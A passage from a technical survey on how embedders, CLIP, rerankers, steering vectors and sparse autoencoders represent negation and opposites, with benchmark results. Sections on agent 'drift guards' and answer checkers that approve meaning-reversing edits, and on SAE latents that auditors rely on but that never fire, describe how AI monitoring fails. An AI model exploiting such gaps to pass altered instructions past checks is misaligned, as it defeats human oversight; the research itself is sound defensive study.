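| SemAntoNeg, 8 universal models | 33.3% | 59.2% | 75.2% |
| SemAntoNeg, 3 embedders built on large language models | 33.3% | 65.1% | 77.0% |

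As with the contrasting map for word vectors, the accuracy gained by reweighting must come from a contrast already in the vectors. In the simpler test, reweighting lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by only about one point. But weights learned on simple negation raised SemAntoNeg accuracy by only 2.4 points, and the larger gains in the table required training examples from SemAntoNeg itself. The remaining errors don't prove that the information is missing, because the adapter can only stretch or shrink existing dimensions, and polarity may lie along a combination of them.

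Cao's simpler test also mixes polarity with wording, because the negated copy keeps nearly every word of the original while the paraphrase replaces many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two by writing four variants of each sentence. Two agree with the original and two reverse it, and each pair has one variant close to the original wording and one far from it.

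When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded agreements, 13 of 18 combinations of encoder set-up and task had an AUROC of exactly 0, so every reversal scored as more similar than every agreement. When the reversals and agreements shared equal amounts of wording, AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 at separating complete reversals from equally close paraphrases. The individual figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten pairs, but they suggest that the best encoders represent the reversal and that differences in wording outweigh it in a plain cosine similarity.

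### Encoded but outweighed in image search

OpenAI's CLIP encodes images with one network and captions with another. Contrastive training places each photo's vector near its caption's, so a search can rank photos by their similarity to a caption. Alshehri and colleagues tested a small version of CLIP on photos with labelled objects. The caption "a X" ranked photos containing the object above those without it with an AUROC of 0.88. The caption "no X" should have reversed that order, but it produced almost the same ranking, with an AUROC of only 0.11 for placing photos without the object higher.

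The researchers then subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The resulting differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. Ranking photos by this difference alone favoured those without the object, with an AUROC of 0.70. The score for a photo with vector v therefore has two parts that pull in opposite directions:

v · t("not X") = v · t("X") + v · difference

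The second part was correctly higher on average for photos without the object (0.008) than for photos with it (−0.017). But the first part raises the scores of photos with the object by more than this difference, so the total is still higher for the wrong photos. When the researchers amplified the part of the negated caption's vector at right angles to "X", the AUROC rose from 0.12 to about 0.66. They conclude that the text encoder represents negation but the comparison step loses it.

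That conclusion holds better for some wordings than for others. The right-angled part ranked photos with an AUROC of 0.65 for "not a X" but only 0.53 for "no X", barely above chance. For "neither A nor B", its AUROC was 0.17, meaning it usually ranked the wrong photos higher, so amplifying it couldn't help. CLIP's text vectors may still distinguish these captions from affirmative ones, but not in a way that matches the image vectors.

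The researchers' fix uses a language model, rather than CLIP, to handle the negation. The language model identifies which objects the caption denies, CLIP estimates the probability p that each object is present, and the system uses 1 − p for the denied ones. This raised the AUROC for "no X" to 0.89, which shows that CLIP detects objects well.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, the main benchmark for this problem. Its tasks include finding images that contain some things but not others, and picking the right caption for an image from four options. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) report current scores on the caption task. The scores here are for everyday photos from the COCO collection, and random guessing would score 25%.

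| Model | Correct caption only affirms | Affirms and denies | Only denies | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% | 39.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on negated captions | 73.1% | 54.7% | 33.2% | 54.2% |
| CLIP with denials scored separately | 76.6% | 75.5% | 84.5% | 78.7% |

CLIP's 6.8% is far below chance because CLIP gives higher scores to captions that mention things in the photo, even when the caption denies them. The method in the last row uses a small text model to cut the denied phrase out of the caption, then lowers the caption's score based on evidence that the denied object is in the photo. With the newer encoder SigLIP 2, the method raised accuracy from 25.1% to 84.8%. Part of the gain depends on having all four options available, because the method scores each object relative to the others mentioned. Without that comparison, its accuracy with CLIP was 70.3%.

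NegBench's retrieval scores are harder to interpret. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that they record whether a search finds the target image, but not whether the other results respect the negation. The paper's own evaluation checks both, and most of the negation-trained models it tested did only slightly better than CLIP.

Larger encoders haven't solved the problem. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) tested unmodified encoders on searches with many confusing images, and they clustered at 61–65% on a standard ranking score regardless of size. Encoders that match text to sound fail in the same way. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), they still favoured audio containing the sound that a query excluded, though less strongly than they did for affirmative queries.

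### Comparing two vectors or reading two texts

The standard test for negation in text search is NevIR, which Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme introduced in 2023. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation and two queries, one for each document. A system gets credit for an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times, so it gets one query right and scores 0. Scores below 25% therefore suggest that a system is insensitive to negation, not necessarily that it ranks the documents the wrong way round.

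van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original experiments and added newer models.

| Type of system | Range of scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 2.0% | TF-IDF |
| Encoders that compare two vectors | 6.5–39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Cross-encoders | 24.9–65.2% | jina-reranker-v2 |
| Language models that reorder a list | 11.4–77.3% | o3-mini |

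Cross-encoders and list-reordering language models are rerankers, which read the query and the documents together. Attention can then connect a "not" in a document with the part of the query that it affects. A sentence-embedding model must compress each document into a vector before any query arrives, so it can't select the details that matter to a particular query. However, search systems can compute and store millions of these vectors in advance, whereas a reranker must process the documents again for every query. Search systems therefore usually apply rerankers only to a short list retrieved by a faster method.

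Cross-encoders, which read both texts together, don't always do well. One scored 24.9%, no better than guessing, and several others scored below GritLM-7B, which compares only two vectors. Petcu and colleagues found that systems of every type did worse on NevIR when the negation was a prefix or implicit in a word than when it was an explicit "not".

*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu et al., 2026) placed the NevIR documents in larger pools of search results, so its scores can't be compared directly with those in the table. A search that combined vectors and word matching chose the right document for 52% of single queries but got only 11% of the pairs right, as expected from a system that mostly ignores negation. Reranking the top 20 results with the cross-encoder BGE raised the pair score to 43%, and reranking with the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 59%.

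Qwen graded each document separately from 0 to 4. When the two grades differed, the document with the higher grade was the correct one 92% of the time. But in 27% of cases both documents got the same grade, usually the highest. So even a model that read the query and document together often rated a document and its near-opposite as full answers to the same query.

Training encoders on negation helps them handle it, but often makes them worse at ordinary search. Truong and colleagues raised MPNet's NevIR score from 8.1% to 40.6%, while its average on general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Van den Elsen and colleagues raised another encoder's NevIR score to about 50%. That encoder didn't improve on a separate test of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", but a cross-encoder trained the same way did.

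The evidence in an October 2026 benchmark that current embedders are insensitive to negation is weaker than it looks. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, rewrote documents to support the opposite claim and compared how search systems scored the two versions. The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in only 56% of pairs. The word-matching method BM25 did so in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits. But the queries described only a topic, not which claim to find, so an embedder that fully captured the negation could still score both versions about equally. BM25 only counts words, so its higher scores for the originals must come from changes in wording or length.

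### What happens when similarity serves as a check

Software that runs AI agents often uses a cosine-similarity cutoff to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias examined a deployed "drift guard" that was meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original, by flagging any similarity below 0.60. It caught none of 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, because all of them scored at least 0.83. Replacing "Withhold the study drug" with "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96.

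The cutoff was too low, since the guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but raising it wouldn't have fixed the problem. Even a cutoff chosen using the test answers gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) of at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. The guard did worse on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity than it did on negation.

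Frias also ran standard components from popular agent software at their default settings. In 20% to 90% of cases, a LangChain filter meant to remove redundant documents dropped the one that disagreed. A LlamaIndex answer checker accepted 43% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Replacing cosine similarity with a model trained to detect contradictions gave an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of sentences, but only 0.53 on a separately written set.

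Researchers have measured the confusion of a statement with its reversal in a deployed drift guard, in standard deduplication and grading tools, and in search rankings. Frias used small test sets, tested a single deployed system and didn't record any resulting harm. None of these experiments tested a content filter that blocks text for its similarity to known harmful examples, so the risk to such filters is only inferred. A filter of this kind could block "Vaccines do not cause autism" along with the claim it denies, but how often this happens would depend on the encoder, the cutoff and how closely the denial repeats the claim's wording.

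## Opposites on one axis or on two

A model could store "hot" and "cold" as the two ends of one direction, like positive and negative numbers, or as two separate features that are each present or absent. A probe can separate hot inputs from cold ones in either case, so the high probe scores for antonyms don't distinguish between the two arrangements. The difference matters for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. A developer who subtracts a "rudeness" direction to get politeness assumes that politeness lies at the other end of the same direction.

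### What each arrangement predicts

In the simplest version of each arrangement, the activations would be:

| | Hot | Neutral | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two features | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Researchers usually build a steering vector by averaging the activations over examples that have a property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. If the comparison examples are neutral, the "hot" vector is 1 when hot and cold share one axis, and (1, 0) when they are separate features. Subtracting this vector twice from a hot input gives −1 on the shared axis, which is cold, but (−1, 0) with separate features, which doesn't match hot, cold or neutral inputs. Later layers might treat (−1, 0) as the absence of heat, or they might produce nonsense.

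If the comparison examples are cold, the two-feature vector is (1, −1), and subtracting it once from a hot input gives (0, 1), which is cold. So a developer can get the opposite by subtraction even when the model has two separate features, because the vector contains both.

A probe trained on hot against cold can't distinguish the two arrangements either, because it gives neutral inputs a middling score under both. A better test is to train the probe on hot against neutral and then apply it to cold. Cold scores below neutral if hot and cold lie on one axis, and the same as neutral if they are two features at right angles.

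### How unrelated features come to share an axis

Features can also point in opposite directions without having opposite meanings. A model has more features than dimensions, and one way to save space is to put two features on one axis with opposite signs, an arrangement called an antipodal pair. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studies this with a toy model that squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then tries to recover them:

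h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With two features and one dimension, we can set W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the recovered values are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) |

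When only one of the two opposite features is active, the model recovers it exactly, because ReLU sets the other's negative reading to zero. When both are active, they cancel, so the weaker one disappears and the stronger one shrinks. If they are equally strong, the input looks as if neither were active.

The benefit of sharing an axis depends on how often the features occur together. In Bal's data, each feature is independently present with probability p, and when present, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. With b = 0, the average squared error is p²/3 if the two features share the axis, and p/3 if one feature gets the whole axis and the other is dropped. If each feature is present 5% of the time, sharing produces a twentieth of the error.

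Bal trained a larger version with 32 features and 8 dimensions. It represented 22 of the features and dropped the rest, and some of the 22 formed pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, with cosines as low as −0.9999. The features were independent random numbers with no meaning, so opposite directions are poor evidence of opposite meanings.

Antonyms may be poorly suited to sharing an axis, since people often use them together. If a model put "hot" and "cold" at opposite ends of one axis, they would cancel out when both were equally active at the same token, as they might be after "hot and cold taps".

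### Why a sparse autoencoder splits an axis

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't represent a signed feature. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one learned feature, or latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the latent's direction. Since f is never negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that a single latent can therefore represent only one end of an axis running from male to female, and representing both ends takes two latents.

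Opposite latents occur in practice. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) described latents in GPT-2 small whose directions had cosines close to −1, and conjectured that they came from a failure of optimisation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found evidence against this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They studied dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a near-exact opposite. When the researchers removed the directions that the dense latents covered and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned far fewer dense latents, but removing an equal number of ordinary latents had much less effect. The pairs therefore reflect something in the model's own activations.

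The two ends of these axes are rarely antonyms. Some pairs track a token's position in the text, and one tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word. Others change meaning between documents. In one text, a latent was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each end of such pairs and used a language model to judge which end the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge did not pick an end in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. A label based on one document would therefore be misleading in another.

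Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, worked out when an ideal SAE would split a variable in two. SAE training penalises the total size of the activations. For data along a single line, each activation is roughly the distance from the bias, the point that the SAE outputs when no latent is active, so the penalty is smallest when the bias is at the median of the data.

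Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4. With the bias at the median of 0, one latent pointing upwards can represent every value. If the values are instead 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving the bias from 0 to the median of 2 cuts the total activation from 10 to 6, but the SAE then needs a second latent pointing downwards for the values below 2. Dorrell proves that when the penalty is weak, a variable gets one latent if it sits at its minimum more than half the time, and an antipodal pair if it sits there less than half the time.

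Simulations matched this threshold, which also explains why dense latents are never active on more than half of all tokens. The proof covers only data that vary along one line and an SAE with an ideal encoder, but it shows that finding two opposite latents doesn't mean the model stores two features, since the SAE may have split one variable between them. Consistent with this, Dorrell notes that the dense pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations.

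### Letting activations go negative

Zhu and colleagues' SAE, AbsTopK, changes one step of a common design. A TopK SAE computes a score u_i for each latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK ignores the sign when choosing which scores to keep:

z_i = u_i if |u_i| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

For scores of 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. In Zhu and colleagues' main illustration, one latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

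Across four small models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most levels of sparsity. Its advantage in steering was smaller. On HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, steering Qwen3-4B at layer 18 raised its safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. Steering with the difference between average activations, which requires labelled examples, raised it to 80.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.2 with TopK and 75.8 with the difference between averages.

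Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, let each latent decide separately whether to be active and how strongly. For a latent with direction d, the activation a comes from

t = d · (x − b_dec)

π = αt + β

a = ReLU(g₊t + c) if π > δ₊

a = −ReLU(−g₋t + c) if π < −δ₋

a = 0 otherwise

The number t measures how far the input lies along the latent's direction. The gate π determines which side is active, if either, and the thresholds δ₊ and δ₋ define a dead zone where the latent stays at zero. The gains g₊ and g₋ and the offset c set the size of the activation. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the activations. Using the same threshold and gain for both sides worked equally well, and Wieciech and colleagues recommend that simpler version.

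If a share p of all features came in exactly opposite pairs, a sign-aware SAE would need only 1 − p/2 times as many latents as an ordinary one. Wieciech and colleagues tested this saving at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents against an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768, both averaging 64 active latents per token. The smaller SAE explained nearly the same share of the variance in the activations, from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more, and its share of latents that were never active was 35 to 82 points lower.

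AbsTopK did worse in their benchmark than in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. At one site in Pythia-1B, it explained 66.6% of the variance, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary gated SAE and 74.1% for the sign-aware one, all at full width. The AbsTopK SAE also used a different kind of encoder, so its negative activations may not be the reason for its lower score.

Wieciech and colleagues then checked whether the two sides of a latent mean opposite things. They took 150 sign-aware latents that were active on both sides and had two language models judge unlabelled text samples from each side. Among the 135 latents on which the models agreed, only 2 (1.5%) showed a coherent opposition. The models rated the two sides as unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly matched latents (65%) and for near-opposite pairs in an ordinary gated SAE (63%). The models may have missed some oppositions,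 because their agreement was only moderate and both could at least partly interpret both sides for just 36% of the latents.

Geometry helps explain why unrelated features end up sharing a direction. Suppose two features never occur at the same time, are equally common and have directions with a cosine of c, where c is zero or negative. Representing both with the best single direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing. Features at right angles lose only half, so an SAE with too few latents may still merge them.

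Signed latents nevertheless had roughly opposite effects at positive and negative values. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value, and measured how the log-probabilities of all possible next words changed. The correlation between the two sets of changes averaged −0.83, where mirror images would give −1. For random directions of the same length, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.49, because pushing either way disrupted the model similarly. Near-opposite pairs from the ordinary gated SAE also gave positive correlations, from 0.38 to 0.71. So flipping a signed latent's sign reliably reverses its effect on the next word, but the result will seldom be what a person would call the opposite.

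### Sentiment, traits and subtraction

Zhu and colleagues use sentiment as an example of a single axis. But if one number held the sentiment of a whole sentence, the praise and criticism in "The acting was superb and the plot was dreadful" would cancel, and the sentence would look neutral. The model could still hold a positive value at "superb" and a negative one at "dreadful", since each token has its own activation. To tell mixed reviews from neutral ones at the final token, though, it would need at least one more number.

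A direction that separates positive reviews from negative ones therefore doesn't show whether a model stores sentiment on one axis or two. Separate SAE latents for praise and criticism wouldn't show this either. Most words are neutral, so the median is neutral too, and by Dorrell's argument a standard SAE would give each side its own latent even if the model used a single axis. A more informative experiment would build the direction from positive and neutral text only, then test whether negative text scores below neutral text and whether subtracting the direction from the model's activations on neutral text makes it produce criticism.

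One case against a single axis is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose features for "synonym" and "antonym" don't point in opposite directions.

For personality traits, even the sign of a steering vector's effect is uncertain. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built steering vectors for individual attention heads in three models and tested five concepts, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Some vectors detected a concept well, but adding them weakened it and subtracting them strengthened it. When this happened, later heads that also detect the concept shifted as if the concept were absent. The researchers used this shift to decide which vectors to flip, without generating any text. Flipping them improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

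How far apart the positive and negative examples are doesn't predict how well steering works either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the two.

Subtracting a trait could produce its opposite, its mere absence or incoherent text. A score for the trait alone can't distinguish these outcomes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly replies express a trait from 0 to 100, and measured how the rating changed as steering increased. That scale suits its purpose of finding which traits steering can amplify. But a neutral reply and a warmly polite one would both score about 0 for rudeness, so an experiment on subtraction needs at least three measures:

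| Result of subtracting "rude" | Rudeness | Politeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite trait | Falls | Rises | Holds |
| Mere absence | Falls | Unchanged | Holds |
| Breakdown | Falls | Unchanged or falls | Falls |

The size of the subtraction also matters. Torop and colleagues note that steering too strongly in either direction makes text incoherent, and they measured effects only within the range where it stayed readable. A small subtraction might remove rudeness and a larger one might produce politeness, or the text might become incoherent before it becomes polite. The available experiments show that subtraction can weaken a trait or, with an inverted vector, strengthen it, but not that it generally produces the opposite trait.

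In the two-feature toy model, the features form an antipodal pair, so subtracting enough of feature 1 turns on feature 2, whatever feature 2 means. A developer who measured only rudeness and politeness would miss an unrelated feature turning on.

### What a catalogue of features can miss

Auditors who want to monitor a model for a concept often look for the SAE latent whose direction best matches it. Bal tested how reliable these matches are, using the toy model with 22 represented features and an SAE with 128 latents. The SAE had recovered all 22 features by the usual standard, which is a cosine of at least 0.90 regardless of sign. But for two of them, the matching latent was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature.

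Both failures came from antipodal pairs. Feature 8 and latent 78 had an absolute cosine of 0.9997, but they pointed in opposite directions. The latent was active on every input that contained feature 1, which sat at the other end of the same axis. A monitor that used latent 78 to detect feature 8 would never detect it. Steering with the latent still worked. When Bal forced it to a negative value, feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other features moved on average.

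The matching method doesn't establish Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned only one latent for each shared axis. Because the method ignores sign, it would select a backwards latent with a cosine of −0.9997 over a correctly oriented one with 0.9990. A latent that can't go negative can't reconstruct the other end of its axis, so an SAE that reconstructs feature 8 well needs other latents to do it. The SAE may therefore have had a usable latent for feature 8 that the method missed.

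There is little evidence from real models. Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a looser cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them was never active. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate, and Bal didn't show that an antipodal pair caused this inactivity.

A catalogue can also lack one side of a contrast because that side is the SAE's baseline. Because most sentences are affirmative, Dorrell's theory implies that if a model stored polarity as a single variable, an ideal SAE would have a latent for "negated" but none for "affirmative". It would represent "affirmative" by leaving the "negated" latent at zero. The SAE could reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, but an auditor searching for an "affirmative" feature would not find one.

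Alternatively, the missing side may be rare. Suppose an axis has the value 1 on 10% of tokens, −1 on 0.1%, and zero on the rest. An SAE that dropped the negative end would lose only about 1% of the axis's total squared size, and far less of the total across all axes. Its average reconstruction score would barely change, even if the negative end was the one that mattered for safety.

An auditor can catch many of these gaps with little effort by collecting examples of both sides, such as permissions and prohibitions, and counting how often the chosen latent is active on each. If a latent labelled "prohibition" stays at zero on real prohibitions, the label is wrong or the latent points the wrong way, even if its cosine similarity is good.

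## Negation in text: scope, polarity words and benchmark results

To interpret a sentence containing "not", a model needs more than a feature that is active whenever the word appears. It also has to identify which words the "not" applies to and which conclusions still follow. Early language models did badly on tests of these skills. The best models of 2026 get perfect scores on some tests and low scores on others, though faults in the tests cause some of the low scores.

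### What a reader has to work out

"Not all the guests left" means that at least one guest stayed. "All the guests did not leave" can mean the same thing, but it can also mean that every guest stayed. The two readings differ in whether "not" applies to "all" or only to "leave":

not (for every guest x, x left): at least one guest stayed

for every guest x, not (x left): every guest stayed

Sometimes the scope of a negation leaves out the main event. In "Not the first time that they pulled that off", an example from *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), "not" applies only to "the first time", and the sentence implies that they did pull it off. A prefix usually has an even smaller scope. In "The unmarried man left", "un-" applies only to "married". Two negatives cancel only when the word and its negated form are contradictories, as in "not unmarried".

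Negation also reverses which inferences hold. "Ann owns a dog" implies "Ann owns an animal", but when both sentences are negated, the inference holds only in the other direction, so "Ann doesn't own an animal" implies "Ann doesn't own a dog". Linguists call a context upward monotone if replacing a specific word with a more general one always keeps a true sentence true, and downward monotone if replacing a general word with a more specific one does. Each added negation reverses the direction of inference.

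Some downward monotone contexts contain no negative word. In an example from *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (2018), "Every student left" implies "Every tall student left", so the sentence is downward monotone in its noun. It is upward monotone in its verb, since "Every student left early" implies "Every student left". A reader therefore has to determine the direction separately for each part of the sentence.

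### Finding the scope

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether two fairly small models could find a negation word in a sentence and identify its scope. Each prompt contained ten solved examples but no instructions. In the scope task, the negation word was marked, and the model had to give the scope in one of four formats. It had to copy out the scope, put brackets around it, give its last word ("often" in "I do not call customer service often"), or label each token 1 if it was inside the scope and 0 if it was outside.

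| Task | GPT-J-6B | Qwen3-4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Bracket the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Label each token | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

A model that can copy out the scope has also found its last word, so Qwen's drop from 76.0% to 32.6% can't come only from failing to find the scope. The models probably had trouble inferring the task from the examples. Their scores on the first task support this, because the only negation words in the data were "not", "no" and "n't".

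Yanaka and Yamamoto also extracted a vector for each task and inserted it into prompts without examples, as Todd and colleagues did for antonyms. On the task of finding the negation word, the best vectors reproduced about 90% of the answers GPT-J had got right with examples, and about 80% of those Qwen had got right. On the task of finding the scope, they reproduced between 0% and 50%. Finding the scope may be too complex for one vector to trigger, although this task was also harder because it required longer answers.

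### Words that need a negative context

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words that sound wrong in a plain affirmative sentence but acceptable in a negative or similar context, which linguists say "licenses" them.

| Licensing context | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | She does not drink milk anymore | She drinks milk anymore |
| "Few" | Few of them ever saw her again | Some of them ever saw her again |
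| Question | Have you sent it yet? | You have sent it yet |

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three strengths of negative polarity item (NPI). "Ever" is weak and works in questions, comparisons and "if" clauses as well as with negatives. "Anymore" is strong and needs a negative or a near-negative such as "hardly". "Either" is stronger still, so "She does not drink milk either" is acceptable but "Does she drink milk either?" is not.

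The licensing word also has to be in the right place. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) contrasts "No managers that respected the guard have had any luck" with "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck". Both have "no" before "any", but the second is ungrammatical because the scope of "no" is limited to the relative clause "that respected no guard". A model that only checks whether a negative word comes before "any" can't distinguish the two sentences.

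The linguist William Ladusaw proposed that NPIs need a downward monotone context. This explains why "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable while "Some student with any sense left" is not. The rule has exceptions, since NPIs also occur with "most", which isn't downward monotone. Still, according to *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021), people's judgements of which inferences a context allows predict their judgements of whether an NPI sounds right in it. A model that handles NPIs correctly might therefore be tracking which inferences a context allows.

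Güven and colleagues tested this grammatical skill with 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages. They made each pair by taking a natural sentence containing an NPI and removing or replacing the licensing word. A model passes an item if it gives the original sentence a higher probability than the altered one, so guessing scores 50%. On the 212 English pairs, all 12 multilingual models scored between 98.1% and 99.1%. A simple model that uses only five words at a time scored 62.3%, so the larger models must use more than the nearest words. Scores were lower in some other languages, such as Dutch, where Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% and Gemma 3 27B scored 95.8%.

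Researchers disagree about how models do this. The 2021 paper studied an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. Its probe for contexts that license NPIs also worked on types of context it wasn't trained on, which suggests that the network represents these contexts in a common way. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching on transformers and found no single mechanism for NPI licensing. In Pythia 1B, different attention heads and MLPs mattered for "no", "if", superlatives and other contexts. By contrast, a few heads in the middle layers handled all seven constructions in which a word such as "who" stands for a missing object.

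Kumon and Yanaka suggest that transformers may not use monotonicity as a general rule. The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same type of network, because several separate mechanisms could write to the same direction in the residual stream, where a probe would detect one shared signal.

Scores on negative polarity items (NPIs) are weak evidence that a model understands negated sentences. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in 99.1% of the English pairs, yet Yoon and colleagues found that its instruction-tuned version repeated its original answer 71% of the time after they negated the question. Training on next-word prediction directly teaches a model that "ever" often follows "hardly", but it encourages valid inference only indirectly. The NPI results show that models encode which words create a negative context and how far that context extends.

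### A short history of the benchmarks, 2020–2023

In 2020, two studies concluded that BERT largely ignored "not". BERT is a Google model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* tested it on 18 sentence pairs, such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". The smaller version of BERT always had the right category among its top five guesses for the affirmative sentence, but adding "not" changed its first guess in only three pairs. The other study, by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, also found that models tend to repeat words they have just read.

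*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended Ettinger's test to 770 pairs built from a template and 750 pairs written by GPT-3. Adding "not" changed BERT's first guess in 54% of the template pairs and 36% of the GPT-3 pairs, up from 17% of the original 18. The small test had therefore exaggerated BERT's insensitivity to negation, though the first guess still often stayed the same. This measure is generous because it counts any change as sensitivity to negation, even a switch from "bird" to the equally false "songbird" after "A robin is not a".

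BERT's accuracy on affirmative sentences fell from 100% to between 55% and 58% on the larger sets, but this does not measure how it handles negation. Many of these sentences have several good endings, and people who completed them gave the expected word only 46% to 59% of the time.

The original test was also too small to rank models. Shivagunde and colleagues estimated that it had a 1% chance of detecting the difference between the two best models. The GPT-3 set raised this chance to nearly 100%. The template set had slightly more pairs but raised it only to 4%, since a test also needs items on which the models differ.

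Truong and colleagues tested generative models on six negation benchmarks and found that larger models often did worse. In one benchmark, models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of". The error score was the weighted share of their top predictions that appeared on a list of wrong answers, such as "medicine". The smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, had the lowest error score. GPT-J-6B scored 0.083 and the much larger GPT-3 scored 0.172. However, a small model may avoid "medicine" only because it hasn't learned what ibuprofen is. Any word that isn't on the list counts as correct, even an irrelevant one.

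A simple calculation shows how greater knowledge can lower a model's score on negated questions. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Let k be the chance that the model picks the right one when the question is affirmative, and n the chance that it takes a negation into account. Then

accuracy on the negated question = nk + (1 − n)(1 − k)

| Hypothetical model | k | n | Accuracy on negated questions |
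|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.10 | 26% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% |

The medium model does worst because it has learned the affirmative answer but usually responds as if the negation were absent. Once a model handles negation reliably, what it has learned starts to improve its accuracy. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and Quoc Le, 2022) describes U-shaped curves like this one on several tasks.

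Truong and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions helped more than making it larger. On a three-way inference test with added negations, GPT-3 scored 27%, below chance, while InstructGPT, its instruction-trained successor, scored 64%. But InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 at completing sentences like the one about ibuprofen. It also scored only 47% on MoNLI, a two-way test of reversed inferences such as the one about dogs and animals. The model seemed to apply the rule "a dog is an animal" in the same direction whether or not the sentence was negated.

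### Telling a negation from a near miss

A model can do well on some tests just by spotting "not". For example, if annotators wrote most of a dataset's contradictions by inserting "not", a model could label every pair containing "not" as a contradiction and score well without working out the scope of the negation.

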